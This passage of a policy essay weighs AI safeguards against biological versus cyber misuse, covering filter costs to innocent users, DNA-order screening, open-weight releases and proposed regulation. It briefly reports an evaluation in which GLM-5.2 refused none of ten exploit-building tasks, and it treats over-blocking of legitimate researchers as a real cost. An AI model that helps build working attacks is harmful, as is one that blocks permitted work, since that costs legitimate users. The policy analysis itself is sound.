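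Hacking is harder to block because a request often gives no sign of what the user intends. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It refused none of ten long tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw, which a professional security tester might also do. Fraud is even harder to block, since a message asking a customer to update their payment details can be honest or criminal, depending on who sends it.

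Far more people write software than do laboratory biology, so a cyber safeguard usually affects more legitimate users. In the example, the $4 billion could come from 10 million people each losing $400 of work a year, and the $1 billion from 1 million people each losing $1,000. These are guesses. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that filters may often block legitimate scientific questions, but gives no count of the people affected.

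Almost everyone a biological filter blocks will be innocent, because so few people attempt an attack, but the filter can still be worthwhile because each attacker could do enormous harm. Righetti's main AI scenario implies about five attempts a year worldwide. If AI adds $100 billion of expected harm through those attempts, stopping one is worth nearly $20 billion. If AI instead adds $100 billion of harm through a million criminals who use it for fraud and hacking, stopping one criminal is worth $100,000. If each innocent person blocked loses $1,000, a biological filter is worthwhile even when it blocks nearly 20 million innocent people for each attacker it stops, while the limit for a cybercrime filter is 100.

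A filter could still do much more harm than wasting biologists' working time. If it caused a one-year delay in a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, the loss would be $8.75 billion at Righetti's value per death. A cyber safeguard does similar hidden harm when it stops a defender from finding a flaw before a criminal does. Letting vetted users past the filter would reduce both harms. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes another way to reduce harm, by limiting classifiers to a narrow class of harmful information and leaving most of biology open.

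### Physical checks outside AI

Starting an epidemic requires materials and laboratory work, so suppliers and laboratories can stop an attack that an AI model has helped to plan. Ben_N argues that whether models are open or closed affects their checks much less than it affects model safeguards.

If screening stopped half of all biological attackers in the worked example, the harm that AI adds would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion, and the net benefit of the model safeguard would fall from $29 billion to $14 billion. Screening would also prevent half of Righetti's $17.5 billion baseline, which a safeguard on AI can't reduce. Before counting its own costs, screening would be worth about $59 billion, roughly twice the model safeguard's original $29 billion. The 50% is invented, but whatever share a physical check stops, it has the advantage of also applying to attackers who use an open-weight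 model or no AI at all.

It is unclear how well existing physical checks work. Biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise" to new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, according to a November 2026 article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have weakened unplanned barriers that used to protect people. Safeguards on AI models are more valuable as long as physical checks have gaps.

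Cybercrime has no comparable bottleneck, because a hacker doesn't need a delivery from a regulated supplier. Banks can still delay suspicious payments, and companies can keep backups.

### Can developers correct a safeguard after they see harm?

The harm from a weak safeguard is the harm a stronger one would have prevented each year, multiplied by the number of years before the developer notices the weakness. In the example, if the developer corrects a weak cyber safeguard after one year, the delay costs $10 billion. If AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic attack to 1.05%, as Righetti estimates, there would still be about a 90% chance that no such attack happened in ten years. A developer waiting for evidence of harm might therefore leave a weak biological safeguard in place for all ten years, at an expected cost of $300 billion. Laboratory trials and failed plots could provide earlier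 warning, but only if someone runs the trials or discovers the plots.

Cyber harm can stay hidden too. Lukosiute and colleagues cite Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign that in some cases kept undetected access to American networks for up to five years. Watching for harm and then responding works much better for fraud than for spying or preparations for sabotage.

A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. For both cybercrime and biological attacks, releasing the weights of a very capable model therefore deserves more caution than offering the same model through a website.

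### Four policies

Anthropic argues for putting biology first because the harm from a virus can spread far beyond the original target and improvements in biotechnology have made materials easier to obtain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes his explanation that a disease spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. Unlike fraud losses, which a bank can repay, the harm from an epidemic cannot be undone.

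Irreversibility is a good argument about the severity of a biological attack, but it has little bearing on the probability of one. In Anthropic's trials, people with an unguarded version of Claude wrote much better attack plans than people with only the internet, but a laboratory pilot with eight participants found no benefit. The number of people who would attempt an attack is even less certain. A policy based only on irreversibility could also last forever, because years without an attack would never show that the restrictions had been unnecessary. Anyone who wants to prioritize biological safeguards should therefore say in advance which trial results would lead them to relax those safeguards.

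Lukosiute and colleagues come closest to the view that cybercrime deserves equal attention, although they don't rank the two threats or call for identical safeguards. They warn that policies focused on single catastrophes miss most of the damage. They add that harms they could not measure, including victims' trauma, the suffering of trafficked scam workers and the loss of trust in digital systems, may exceed the direct costs. Unlike an AI-assisted epidemic, which is a forecast, these harms are already happening.

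Large current losses are a strong reason to fight cybercrime, but a much weaker reason to restrict AI models. Most of the losses come from fraud, where criminals can use older models and developers can't easily tell a scam from ordinary correspondence. A government that wanted to reduce fraud quickly would probably achieve more by regulating banks, telephone companies and social networks. Equally strict limits are easier to justify for advanced hacking, where the newest closed models have a clear lead.

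Amodei supports strict limits in both fields, which is compatible with worrying more about biology. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cybersecurity, biological weapons and two other risks. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He argues that Mythos Preview showed the danger to cybersecurity is already here and that biological risks may soon follow. Testing each model for both dangers before release avoids the need to predict which will appear first.

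Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. The problem is worse when the rules cover only some developers. If an American regulator blocked a closed model and a foreign company released an open-weight equivalent six months later, American researchers and defenders would have lost access to the closed model, and attackers would have been delayed by only six months. The rules would do more good if they applied to open-weight releases and other large countries adopted them.

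Ben_N prefers "minimum-viable" governance, with narrow limits on models and more effort elsewhere. He would start with checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment, give defenders early access to new models, and restrict access broadly only as a last resort. His post is mainly about biology, but early access suits cybersecurity even better, because defenders can use a new model to fix flaws immediately. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, supports a similar layered strategy that protects legitimate research. Britain has begun to fund a similar approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, its new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

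Ben_N sees open-weight release as the main difficulty for this approach. If a model gives substantial help with a catastrophe and people can remove its safeguards, it may be too late to act once someone has misused it. He therefore accepts stricter thresholds for releasing weights. Narrow limits would also fail if an attack became cheap, fast and hard to detect, because physical checks only work when an attacker has to do something that others can see. He thinks this is unlikely in the near future, which seems right for biology, but hacking already partly fits that description.

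### The answer depends on the aim

Someone who wants to lower the average yearly loss should use the formula to compare net benefits. On the evidence so far, that comparison favours strict but narrow limits on help with biology, limits on advanced hacking where closed models are ahead of open ones, and little effort to make models refuse anything that might be fraud. It also favours physical checks, which prevent harm whichever model an attacker uses. This ranking depends heavily on the number of would-be attackers. At the low rate in Righetti's appendix, the benefit of a strict biological safeguard would barely exceed its cost, and limits on advanced hacking could easily be worth more.

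Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst case will put biology first even if the average losses are equal, because an epidemic could kill millions of people, while the worst cyber attacks would probably do mainly financial damage. A filter that stops 90% of casual users does little against the most capable attackers, who can run their own models, so preventing the worst case depends more on decisions about open-weight release, physical checks and preparation for outbreaks.

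A government that acts only on harm it has observed will concentrate on cybercrime. Victims have reported hundreds of millions of dollars in AI-related losses to the FBI, but Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. Waiting for observed harm is reasonable when a society can recover from the losses. For epidemics it would mean waiting for the first disaster, so a better rule is to respond to what tests show a model can do. Amodei's position developed in roughly this way. He favoured only transparency while the risks were unclear, and called for binding rules after Mythos Preview demonstrated its hacking skills. The equivalent evidence in biology would be a laboratory trial in which the newest models clearly helped people do the work.
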